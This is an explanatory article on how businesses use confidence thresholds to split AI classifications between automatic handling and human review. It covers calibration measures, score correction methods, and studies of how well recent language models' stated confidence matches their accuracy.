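# Confidence thresholds and evidence display for AI classifications in business workflows

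## How a confidence threshold sorts cases between software and people

Many businesses use a machine-learning classifier to sort emails, invoices, insurance claims, user posts and security alerts that are too numerous for staff to read one by one. The classifier gives each case, such as an email, a label from a fixed list and a confidence score, which is a number (usually from 0 to 1, or a percentage) that should express how likely the label is to be right. The business picks a threshold for that score. If the score is at or above the threshold, software acts on the label without a person checking it first; otherwise, the case usually goes to a person.

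Most of the AI systems that companies run use a confidence threshold to decide which cases software handles and which go to people, according to Sayin, Yang and colleagues in *Rethinking and Recomputing the Value of Machine Learning Models*. They base this on their own experience, not a survey; one of them works at the software company ServiceNow. Their example is customer support, where handing a request to a human agent is a nuisance, but misreading it and sending the customer down the wrong path is worse.

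### One email from arrival to outcome

In a hypothetical case, a customer writes to an online shop: "You took the payment for my order twice. Please return the second one before Friday." The shop's model assigns the label "refund request" with a score of 0.94. This is above the shop's threshold of 0.9, so software opens a refund form, fills in the order number and sends the customer an acknowledgement without anyone at the shop having read the email.

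With a score of 0.81, the same email would have gone to a review queue with "refund request" as the suggested label. The reviewer can confirm the label, which starts the refund process as before, or correct it to "duplicate charge" if the card processor took the payment twice. The shop labels these cases separately because the finance team has to cancel the extra payment at the processor. If the customer had mentioned that the bank had opened a dispute, the reviewer could escalate the email to a colleague with the authority to deal with the bank.

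The correct label was "duplicate charge", so the version with the score of 0.94 ended in an error that no reviewer had a chance to catch. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) calls this kind of failure "silent".

The reviewer can catch a wrong label, but a label and a score alone give her little to check it with. If the score is accurate, about 19 in 100 emails with a score of 0.81 have a wrong label, but the score doesn't show whether this email is one of them or which words led to its label. She can read the whole email and classify it herself, which takes moments for an email but much longer for a forty-page claim file, or she can accept the suggestion. Researchers call accepting a wrong suggestion overreliance. She can check the label more directly if the screen shows evidence, for example by highlighting "took the payment for my order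 twice" and displaying the shop's definition of "duplicate charge" next to it.

Microsoft's Content Understanding, a service that extracts values from documents, also returns the region of the document each value came from, so that a person can verify it. Microsoft calls this grounding. Microsoft's *Azure Content Understanding citations* describes the output as page numbers and boxes, which a customer's own software can draw on the page. A box lets a person check an invoice total quickly. It helps less with a label like "duplicate charge", which depends on a rule that isn't in the email.

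### Where businesses use thresholds now

Ticket routing often involves more than one threshold. Salesforce's *Learn About Einstein Classification Apps* describes a tool that fills in fields on a support ticket, such as its reason or priority. At the highest confidence, the tool saves the value automatically. At lower confidence, it preselects a value, marked BEST, for the agent to confirm, or offers three values to choose from. The saving threshold must be higher than the preselection threshold, as Salesforce's *Turn on Einstein Classification Apps* explains, and a saved value can trigger the rules that send the ticket to a particular agent. In a post for administrators, Salesforce reported that most customers set the preselection threshold fairly low, since the agent can still correct the value, and the saving threshold higher.

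UiPath, which sells automation software, sets a separate threshold for each label in its email classifier. A score at or above the threshold counts as "yes, this label applies", and a lower score counts as "no". A "no" goes to a person only if the business builds that step, as in UiPath's example of high-value transactions, where staff review the predictions that fall below the threshold. For a label such as "urgent", UiPath suggests a threshold that catches every urgent request, even if some ordinary ones also enter the priority queue.

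In document processing, each field has its own confidence score. In Microsoft's example, an invoice total with a score under 0.80 sends the document to manual review. Microsoft also suggests setting a higher threshold for a contract's termination date than for a comments field. It lists claims management as a use of its service, but that doesn't show how insurers set their thresholds.

Meta's *How enforcement technology works* describes a content moderation process in which one model predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a second system then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a review team. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the company would tune its filters to require much higher confidence before taking content down, in a statement quoted in Kayyali (2025), *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*. For less severe violations, Meta would wait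 for a user to report the post, so a low score there leads to no action. R Street Institute's *Meta’s bet on decentralized moderation could be working* reports that Meta's count of wrongful removals in the United States had halved by the end of March. Meta names the higher confidence requirement as a main reason, but it had also switched off some faulty systems in the same months. The count also excludes harmful posts that a higher threshold lets through.

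The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles workplace injury figures, has an unusually long record of using a confidence threshold to turn employers' written accounts into standard codes. Measure's *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* gives the example of a sanitation worker who slipped while mopping a gym floor and fractured his right arm. That account receives codes for janitor, fracture, arm, fall and floor. Until 2014 people assigned every code. That year the Bureau began to accept a model's code when the model's confidence exceeded a set threshold, and the model assigned 26% of the occupation codes. By 2019 it handled all six coding tasks and assigned about 85% of all codes. The share dropped in 2020, when the Bureau sent every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona" to people, whatever the score, because such cases were new to the model. For 2021–22 the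 share was about 92%.

For yes-or-no questions, such as whether a payment is fraudulent, the score is often the probability of "yes". In that case, a very low score is as informative as a very high one. Muric and Minton (2026) therefore use two thresholds in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*. Software answers "no" below the lower threshold and "yes" at or above the upper one, and people decide the cases in between. Thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9 are equivalent to a single threshold of 0.9 on the probability that the software's answer is right.

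### Automation rate and automated error rate

The Bureau's 92% is an automation rate, the share of cases at or above the threshold. By itself it gives no idea of how many of the automatic codes are wrong. For that a business needs a second figure, the automated error rate:

automation rate = cases at or above the threshold ÷ all cases

automated error rate = wrong cases at or above the threshold ÷ cases at or above the threshold

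Suppose that the online shop receives 1,000 emails and later establishes the right label for each. It compares two thresholds.

| Emails | Number | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated at a threshold of 0.9 | 700 | 14 | 2% |
| Automated at a threshold of 0.7 | 900 | 54 | 6% |
| Added by the lower threshold (scores from 0.7 up to 0.9) | 200 | 40 | 20% |

In the first two rows, lowering the threshold raises the automation rate from 70% to 90% and the automated error rate from 2% to 6%. The first 700 emails are handled the same way under both settings. The lower threshold adds 200 automated emails, and one in five of those is wrong: (54 − 14) ÷ (900 − 700) = 20%. A manager who looks only at the averages could miss this, because the 700 easier emails bring the overall error rate down to 6%. With ten times as many easy emails (7,000, with 140 errors), the same 200 would raise the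 average only from 2% to 2.5%. Before lowering a threshold, the shop should therefore work out the error rate of the added group and decide whether to automate that group based on what an error costs compared with a review.

The error rate also depends on which emails are counted. The 14 errors are 2% of the automated emails but 1.4% of all the emails received, so a report that gives 1.4% as the error rate for automated emails makes the software look more accurate than it is.

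Raising a threshold usually lowers the error rate among automated cases, but not always, as *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) notes. The rate falls only if the classifier is wrong more often on the cases removed from automation than on those that remain.

### Calibration and ranking ability

Confidence scores have two separate qualities, calibration and ranking ability. Scores are well calibrated if they match the model's accuracy, so that about 80% of the cases scored 0.8 are right. They rank well if right classifications tend to score higher than wrong ones, whatever the actual numbers. Suppose two models give five emails the same labels, three right and two wrong, and differ only in their scores.

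| Email | Label | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 2 | right | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 3 | right | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.94 | 0.60 |

Model A is overconfident. Its scores average about 0.97, but only 60% of its labels are right. A manager who reads 0.9 as "nine in ten are right" and sets the threshold there automates all five emails, including the two with wrong labels. But every correct label scores higher than every wrong one, so a threshold of 0.96 automates only the three emails with correct labels. Model B is perfectly calibrated on these emails but useless for sorting them, because any threshold up to 0.60 automates all five and any higher one automates none.

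The two faults need different repairs. Labelled cases can show that Model A's 0.95 is far too high, and the business can then correct the numbers and keep the order. This doesn't help with Model B, because its scores don't distinguish between the emails. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, show formally that a correction that preserves the order of the scores leaves the same cases at the top, so the error rate among automated cases stays the same at any given automation rate. They also ran tests on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Temperature scaling, a common correction that adjusts all the scores with one number, improved calibration but left the sorting of right from wrong almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks, which does reorder the cases, improved the sorting most.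 The argument about order applies to any kind of data, though the test results may not carry over from photographs to customer emails.

The same paper compares a score with a perfect ranking, which puts every right classification ahead of every wrong one. Of the 900 emails in the shop's example with scores of 0.7 or more, 846 had the right label and 54 the wrong one, so with a perfect ranking the shop could have automated at least 846 emails without an error. With its actual scores, the 700 highest-scoring emails included 14 errors. Better ranking can narrow that gap without changing any labels, though no real score can close it completely because some emails are ambiguous even to an expert. *On the Value of ML Models* (2021) concludes that a calibrated model can become more valuable when its scores better separate right classifications from wrong ones, even if its accuracy stays the same.

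Vendors do not always make clear which property they have improved. Microsoft's *Azure Content Understanding GPT-5 Series Guide* (2026) reports that confidence scores became more accurate in the company's own tests, by about 9% with one underlying model and 14% with another. It measures accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn right case scores higher than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. Model A would get 1.0 despite its inflated numbers, and Model B would get 0.5, the same as chance. The gain is therefore in ranking, and a customer still cannot assume that 80% of cases scored 0.8 are right. This is consistent with the guide's advice to set thresholds separately for each field and recalibrate them after every change of model.

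### Chow's rule and selective classification

The idea is much older than these products. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify a case, and how its error rate and reject rate depend on each other. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) traces the rule to Chow's 1957 paper on character recognition. In its simplest form, the rule assigns a loss of 1 to an error, c to a rejection and 0 to a right answer. Acting on a label that has probability p of being right then has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the system should act when p is greater than 1 − c and reject otherwise. With c = 0.2, it acts when p is above 0.8.

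Researchers now study this problem under the name selective classification. They call the automation rate "coverage" and the automated error rate "selective risk". *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) credits a 2010 paper by El-Yaniv and Wiener with the practice of judging a system by both measures together. Researchers say that a model "abstains" or "rejects", and they often don't specify what happens to the rejected case, which in a business goes to a person.

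Chow's rule only needs a score that puts each case on the correct side of the threshold, not an exact probability. When c is 0.2, for example, the system acts whether p is 0.88 or 0.96, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. But the rule assumes p is the true probability, and a business has only the model's estimate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule is no longer optimal when those estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class, which gave better results on multisensor remote-sensing images.

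## Why a model's stated confidence often differs from its accuracy

The confidence score used in place of the true probability in Chow's rule can come from a trained classifier, from the probabilities a language model assigns to words, or from an estimate the language model writes when asked. None of these is a measured success rate, although they all look like one on a screen.

### Where the number comes from

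A trained classifier calculates a raw value, called a logit, for each label on its list. A function called softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

probability of a label = exp(its logit) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over all labels

The highest of these probabilities becomes the confidence score. Suppose the shop's model calculates logits of 5 for "refund request", 2 for "duplicate charge" and 1 for "delivery question" for the email about the double payment. The exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, so "refund request" gets 148.4 ÷ 158.5 = 0.94. The calculation doesn't use any record of how often the model was right about such emails. The three probabilities must also add up to 1 even when an email fits none of the labels, so a misdirected job application could still get a high score for "delivery question".

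A large language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each token, it uses a softmax to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the answer is a single token, that token's probability can serve as the confidence score. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) had models answer content moderation questions with one digit (0 for "no", 1 for "yes", 2 and 3 for two kinds of inconclusive case) and took the probability of each digit.

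Longer answers are harder to score because the same answer can be worded in many ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. If those three wordings had probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.15, the model would give Paris a probability of 0.95, but no single wording would score above 0.50. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore sample many answers, use another language model to group them by meaning, and take the largest group's share as the confidence. Token probabilities are often unavailable. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) could obtain them for only two of the nine models they tested in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*.

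Any language model can be asked to write its confidence as a number. The prompt in ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), *ConfidenceBench*, asks for a whole number from 0 to 100 and defines 100 as complete certainty and 25 as a random guess among four options. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, then its answer, then its confidence (*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, 2026), so the confidence depends on the reasoning and the answer as well as on the question. But the number is generated text like the rest of the reply, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues caution that it may partly reflect the wording of the prompt. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that written scores in practice take only a handful of values.

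### Reliability diagrams, ECE and the Brier score

To compare scores with accuracy, a business needs cases whose correct labels it knows. It groups them by score, for example from 0.9 to 1.0, and calculates the average score and the share of cases the model classified correctly in each group. A reliability diagram plots the average score on the horizontal axis and the share correct on the vertical axis. Well-calibrated scores lie on the diagonal, and overconfident scores lie below it. The diagram doesn't show how many cases each group contains, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) note in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, so a large gap between score and accuracy may involve very few cases.

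Expected calibration error (ECE) puts the gaps into one number and weights them by group size:

ECE = sum over groups of (cases in group ÷ all cases) × |share right − average score|

Suppose the shop checks 1,000 emails that fall into two groups.

| Emails | Average score | Share right | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.95 | 88% | 0.07 | 0.042 |
| 400 | 0.70 | 72% | 0.02 | 0.008 |

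The ECE is 0.6 × 0.07 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.05. With a threshold of 0.9, the shop would automate the first group and get 72 wrong labels instead of the 30 implied by the scores, an error rate of 12% instead of 5%. For setting a threshold, the gap between confidence and accuracy among the cases above it matters more than the average gap over all cases.

ECE also depends on how the business groups the emails. If the business combines all 1,000 emails into one group, the average score is 0.85 and 81.6% of the classifications are correct, a gap of only 0.034. The gap is smaller because the slightly low scores in the smaller group cancel part of the overconfidence in the larger one.

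The Brier score needs no groups. For each case it takes the difference between the score and the outcome (1 if the label is right, 0 if it is wrong), squares it, and averages the squares:

Brier score = average of (score − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. If every email in the example has exactly its group's average score, the Brier score is (528 × 0.05² + 72 × 0.95² + 288 × 0.30² + 112 × 0.70²) ÷ 1,000 = 0.147. On average, a forecaster gets the lowest Brier score by reporting the true probability rather than an exaggerated one.

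The Brier score reflects more than calibration. If the shop replaced 0.95 with 0.88 and 0.70 with 0.72, its ECE would fall to zero, but its Brier score would fall only from 0.147 to 0.144. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) splits the Brier score into calibration error, information that the confidence score leaves out, and noise in the outcomes. Replacing each confidence score with a new number can remove only the calibration error. In the paper's example, every answer has a confidence score of 0.8, 80% are right, and the other 20% all confuse minutes with hours. The ECE is zero, yet anyone who knew about the confusion could predict which answers would be wrong.

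A constant score like Model B's can also have an ECE of zero, but the Brier score penalizes its inability to rank predictions. If the shop gave every email a score of 0.816, the classifier's overall accuracy, the Brier score would be 0.150. This is slightly worse than with the original scores, which were overconfident but higher for the more accurate group.

### How far off recent language models are

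ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 language models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them write a probability with every answer. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, single words in well-known books, and facts that the models had no means of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. These are some of the results, with one human volunteer for comparison:

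| Answers from | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 |

Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. Accuracy didn't predict calibration well among these models. Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly as accurate as its successor, Opus 4.6, but had twice the ECE. Newer models weren't always better calibrated either, as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models. Flash-Lite's confidence scores were far too high on most of the four kinds of question, while those of Opus 4.6 were somewhat too low on all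 four.

Models with similar average calibration errors can differ at the top of the confidence scale, where businesses usually set their thresholds. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had models fill gaps in proofs and found average calibration errors of 0.12 for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. Among answers with the highest confidence rating, the error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Opus 4.5 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. A threshold at the top rating would therefore have been fairly safe with GPT-5.2 but misleading with Gemini 3.1.

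*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six models on 41 questions about invented finance and insurance documents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, the most recent models in these studies. Each model answered every question three times and gave each answer a confidence from 0 to 100. When given only the documents needed for the answer, GPT-5.6 Sol rated all 123 of its answers at 90 or more, with an average of 98.5, but only 82.9% were right. Fable 5 rated 97 answers at 90 or more, with an average of 94.5, and 94.8% of those were right. Only 65% of the 20 answers it rated from 80 to 89 were right, so a threshold of 80 would also have accepted a much less accurate group of answers.

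The samples are small, and three attempts at the same question are not independent evidence. Sánchez works for the company Toryx and wrote the project's test documents. None of these studies includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, and none uses tickets, invoices or claims from a working business. A company that uses one of the newest models for such work needs to measure calibration on its own cases.

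### Training that keeps rewarding certainty

In an influential paper, Guo and colleagues linked overconfidence in trained classifiers to the way training reduces a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. Raising that probability from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010, even though the network's classification was already correct at 0.90. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, further training can still lower the loss by making its probabilities more extreme. The network makes more mistakes on new cases, many of them with equally extreme probabilities.

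"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" compared a five-layer network designed in 1998 with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. The older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The newer one was more accurate, but its confidence was much higher than its accuracy. Late in the training of a 110-layer network, its probability estimates got worse even as it chose the right label more often. Its loss on test images rose while its error rate on the same images fell from 29% to 27%.

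Calibration also worsened with more layers, wider layers, a training technique called batch normalization, and less weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Guo and colleagues say they can't claim these changes cause miscalibration. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) later found that some newer families of image models were both highly accurate and well calibrated on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Large networks aren't always overconfident, so a buyer can't infer calibration from a model's size.

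### Post-training and rewards for right answers

Language models first learn to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model often has well-calibrated token probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that this is because long training tends to correct miscalibration that is easy to fix. If a base model were right on only 60% of the questions where it gives its preferred answer a probability of 70%, it could reduce its training loss by moving some probability away from that answer on those questions. This requires the model to be able to predict how likely each answer is before it starts to write. Nakkiran and colleagues prove part of this argument and leave part as conjecture.

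Companies then train the base model further, on human preferences among its answers or on other rewards, and the new objective no longer requires probabilities to match frequencies. In an early public example, OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 included plots showing that calibration was worse after this stage than before it. Nakkiran and colleagues tested base and post-trained models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. The models answered in one word, in a sentence or after step-by-step reasoning. Only base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated. Reasoning worsened calibration even in base models, which fits the theory, because a model can't easily predict an answer it hasn't yet worked out.

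Other results from the same period are more favourable. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4 was right on 93% of a group of answers to which it gave an average probability of 0.96, while GPT-3.5 was right on 55% at a similar probability. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested models that take both images and text before and after fine-tuning, and found that calibration improved on more datasets than it worsened on. So further training doesn't always damage calibration, and the effect seems to depend on what the training rewards.

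Training for reasoning models often rewards only right answers. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If it gets 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its average reward is 0.6 whether it states 60% or 100% confidence. If the trainer also subtracts the squared difference between confidence and outcome, as in the Brier score, the average penalty is 0.40 for stating 100% and 0.24 for stating 60%, so only this second reward favors stating 60%. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* states that calibration does not emerge from a reward for correctness and needs training of its own.

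*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports an experiment in which the open model Qwen3-8B learned mathematics from a reward for right answers. During training, its average confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The model became more accurate, but it was too confident even when its answers were wrong. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models tended to become overconfident or underconfident depending on which the reward favoured.

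It is less clear whether more reasoning at the time of use helps. In their moderation tests, Bachar and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning inflated confidence and harmed calibration, so they left it out of their main results. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran GPT-5 at low, standard and high reasoning effort and got Brier scores of 0.141, 0.117 and 0.121, respectively. Going from low to standard effort helped, but the standard and high scores are too close to tell apart. The tests used different models and tasks, so a business can't assume that either result applies to its own workflow.

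### Data that differ from the test data

A model's calibration depends on the mix of cases it classifies. Suppose that four in five emails scored 0.90 are routine and the rest are unusual. The model labels 95% of the routine emails correctly and 70% of the unusual ones, so its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, which matches the score. If a product recall then makes half of the emails at that score unusual, accuracy drops to 82.5%, even though neither the model nor its scores have changed.

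Sánchez tested such a change by giving the six models the same questions with the whole folder of documents, most of them irrelevant. Every model's accuracy fell, by 4 to 18 percentage points. In the two models with the fullest reported figures, confidence scores adjusted only partly or hardly at all.

| Model | Folder | Answers with confidence of 90 or more | Their average confidence | Share of them right | ECE over all answers with a confidence |
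|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | relevant documents only | 123 | 98.5 | 82.9% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | all documents | 118 | 98.4 | 81.4% | 0.19 |
| Fable 5 | relevant documents only | 97 | 94.5 | 94.8% | 0.05 |
| Fable 5 | all documents | 81 | 93.5 | 88.9% | 0.10 |

The last column shows the ECE calculated from the four score ranges for which Sánchez gives results. Fable 5 gave low confidence scores more often with the full folder, but its errors increased more. The same could happen to an insurer that tests a model on selected pages and then runs it on complete claim files. The Bureau of Labor Statistics avoided one such risk in 2020 by sending all cases that mentioned the new disease to people.

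### Ambiguous categories and wrong reference labels

Sometimes the categories are unclear. If the shop's guide doesn't say which label applies when a customer asks for a refund of a double payment, two careful employees may choose differently. If 60% of the staff would choose "refund request" and 40% "duplicate charge", no model can match a randomly chosen employee more than 60% of the time on these emails. A classifier may still label them "refund request" with 0.95 confidence, because the wording closely resembles earlier refund requests.

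Bachar and colleagues let their models give two inconclusive answers, one for insufficient material, such as a video without a transcript, and one for cases that the moderation rules don't settle. They trained a second model to predict errors from these answers, token probabilities and written confidence. When they withheld the inconclusive answers, the combined cost of errors and reviews rose, most visibly for two small Gemini models. They attribute the benefit of these answers to cases in which a model gives a high probability to a wrong answer because the rule is ambiguous or the evidence is missing. Inconclusive answers made up less than 5% of their data, so the models may well miss many ambiguous cases.

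Mistakes in the reference labels can make accurate confidence scores look overconfident. Suppose a model is right on 95% of the cases it scores 0.95, but 5% of the reference labels are wrong, independently of the model's errors. The model will then agree with the reference labels on only about 90% of those cases, and the business will measure a gap of about five points that comes mostly from errors in its own labels.

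In Sánchez's tests, the marking program rejected some correct answers because of their form, such as "$8.4M" where the reference answer was "$8.4 million". Accepting a short list of such equivalents changed 46 answers from wrong to right. Two of the 41 questions also conflicted with their own source documents. Of the wrong answers that came with a confidence score, 72% scored 80 or more under the original marking, compared with about 50% under a provisional corrected marking. Many confident errors remained after the correction. Before a business blames a model for overconfidence, it should have people recheck a sample of the high-confidence cases marked as errors.

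### A field score is not a document score

Even a well-calibrated score misleads if it belongs to a different unit from the one the business acts on. Document software usually scores each field of an invoice separately, while the business pays or rejects the whole invoice. If an invoice has twenty fields, each field is 99% likely to be right and errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are right is

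0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

About 18 in 100 invoices would then contain at least one error, even though every field scored 0.99. Using the lowest field score as the document's score doesn't help, since that is also 0.99. For 95% of invoices to be completely right, each field would need a probability of about 0.9974 of being correct.

Errors in one document are often related. A blurred scan can spoil several fields at once, and then fewer invoices contain errors than a calculation that assumes independence would predict. Without that assumption, field probabilities of 0.99 mean only that between 80% and 99% of invoices are completely right. The lower figure applies if no invoice has more than one error, and the upper figure if each invoice's fields are either all right or all wrong. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, warns against treating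 pages of one document, or invoices from one supplier, as independent. A business can avoid the assumption by checking a sample of complete invoices and counting those without an error. If a payment depends on only three of the fields, it should count the invoices with all three right, which would be 97% if errors were independent.

Confidence in the characters can also be mistaken for confidence in the field. Lonkar describes a bank statement on which a payroll payment appears as (480,000.00), where the brackets mark a negative amount. Software can read every digit correctly and still record the payment as money received. The score for reading the characters would be high even though the field was wrong. Lonkar therefore asks for a confidence score that applies to the unit someone uses to make a decision. The paper is theoretical and reports no new measurements of how often such errors occur.

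### Confidence in an answer and the probability of a class

Sun and colleagues argue that language models have a worse reputation for confidence than they deserve, partly because some evaluations misread the number. When a model answers a yes-or-no question, its written confidence refers to the answer it chose. If it answers "no" with a confidence of 0.95, the probability of "yes" is 0.05. The conversion is simple:

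probability of "yes" = confidence, if the answer is "yes"

probability of "yes" = 1 − confidence, if the answer is "no"

An evaluation that skips this step treats the 0.95 as the probability of "yes". If the correct answer is "no", the Brier score for that case is then 0.95² = 0.90 instead of 0.05² = 0.0025. The same mistake in live software could block a legitimate payment, for example if a model answers "not fraud" with a confidence of 0.95 and the fraud system uses that number as the probability of fraud.

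Sun and colleagues tested nine models on three sets of yes-or-no questions. After the conversion, the scores separated "yes" cases from "no" cases fairly well. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the separation averaged 0.80 and ranged from 0.41, only moderately better than chance, to 0.95.

The argument has limited relevance to automation. A threshold that accepts both confident "yes" and confident "no" answers uses the probability of the more likely answer. That probability equals the model's written confidence whenever the written confidence is at least 0.5, as it was in more than 97% of the cases that Sun and colleagues examined. In those cases, converting the confidence to the probability of "yes" and back doesn't change which answers pass the threshold or which of them are wrong.

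The argument also doesn't explain the overconfidence that ffrench-Constant and colleagues or Sánchez found. Both studies compared a model's confidence in its chosen answer with whether that answer was right, which is the comparison a business needs when it decides whether to act on a label. With more than two labels, the conversion can't be done this simply, because a confidence of 0.95 in "refund request" leaves 0.05 for all the other labels together and doesn't show how much of that belongs to "duplicate charge".

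## How to build and correct a usable confidence score

If a classifier's confidence scores don't match its accuracy, a business can correct the scores or build a better score. Correction takes less work because it needs only a calibration set, a collection of labelled cases that the model didn't train on. The two usual correction methods are temperature scaling and isotonic regression.

### Temperature scaling

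Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T, called the temperature, before softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

corrected probability of a label = exp(its logit ÷ T) ÷ sum of exp(logit ÷ T) over all labels

A temperature above 1 lowers high scores, and a temperature below 1 raises them. For a yes-or-no question, the adjusted score can be calculated from the original score. A score of 0.98 means odds of 0.98 ÷ 0.02 = 49 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 49 is 3.89. Dividing the logarithm by a temperature of 2 gives 1.95. This is equivalent to taking the square root of the odds, so the new odds are 7 to 1 and the new probability is 7 ÷ 8 = 0.875.

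To find T, the business tries different values on the calibration set. For each value, it takes the negative logarithm of the probability given to each correct label and averages the results. It then keeps the T with the lowest average. Suppose the model scores 100 yes-or-no cases at 0.98 and gets 88 of them right. The average is 0.487 at T = 1, 0.367 at T = 2 and 0.397 at T = 3, so 2 is the best of the three. Sun and colleagues set a minimum of 40 calibration cases in their tests. That is very few, because a model with 90% accuracy would make only about four errors.

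With more than two labels, the scaled score also depends on the other logits. The email about the double payment had logits of 5, 2 and 1, and its score of 0.94 falls to 0.74 at T = 2. With only two labels, the same score would fall to about 0.79. Temperature scaling can therefore slightly change how cases rank by score, but it never changes which label the model chooses. A single temperature also can't correct scores that are too high for one label and too low for another.

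### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression can correct each score by a different amount, but a higher original score never gets a lower corrected one. Software sorts the calibration set by score and compares the share of correct labels at neighbouring scores. If the share falls as the score rises, the software merges the two groups and uses their combined share. It repeats this until the share no longer falls as the score rises.

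| Original score | Cases | Share right | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 100 | 72% | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 85% | 0.83 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 81% | 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 93% | 0.93 |

In this example, classifications scored 0.90 were correct less often than those scored 0.80, so the software merges the two groups and gives both their combined accuracy, (85 + 81) ÷ 200 = 83%. The resulting curve has the smallest squared distance from the outcomes of any curve that never falls as the score rises.

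The method can fit almost any pattern of overconfidence, but it also fits chance variation in the calibration cases. If only five of those cases have the top score and all five are right, the corrected score is 1.00, which five cases can't justify. Merging also gives some cases with different original scores the same corrected score, so a threshold can no longer separate the cases originally scored 0.80 from those scored 0.90. Little is lost here, since a difference of four points between groups of 100 could easily be due to chance.

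### Cases that share a score

If the score is the only input, neither method can separate cases that share the same score. Suppose 300 emails come with a written confidence of 0.95. The model labels 97% of the 200 routine emails correctly, but only 70% of the other 100, which mention a second payment. Overall, 264 of the 300 labels are right, so a good correction replaces 0.95 with 0.88. All 300 emails still have the same score, so any threshold automates all of them or none. To automate only the routine ones, the software needs more information, such as whether the email mentions a second payment.

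Dey and colleagues split the Brier score into three parts. A correction can reduce only one of them, the calibration error, which is the average of (score − accuracy at that score)². If every answer in their minutes-and-hours example starts with a confidence of 0.9, correcting it to the true accuracy of 0.8 lowers the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16. The remaining 0.16 comes entirely from the confusion between minutes and hours, which the confidence score doesn't reflect. If the correction must preserve the order of the scores, merging scores can add a further loss.

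### How many thresholds a written confidence offers

Ties are especially common in the confidence scores that language models write. Sun and colleagues tested nine models on yes-or-no questions about a passage, about whether one sentence follows from another, and about biomedicine. They excluded two pairs of model and question set in which the model's replies were often malformed, leaving 25.

Written confidence ranked cases well in the stronger models, but it offered a median of only six usable thresholds (range 1 to 13). In the median pair, 58% of the cases shared the most common value. GPT-4o-mini used just two levels on the sentence questions. A manager who wants to automate the most confident 70% of cases may find that one threshold automates 40% and the next 95%.

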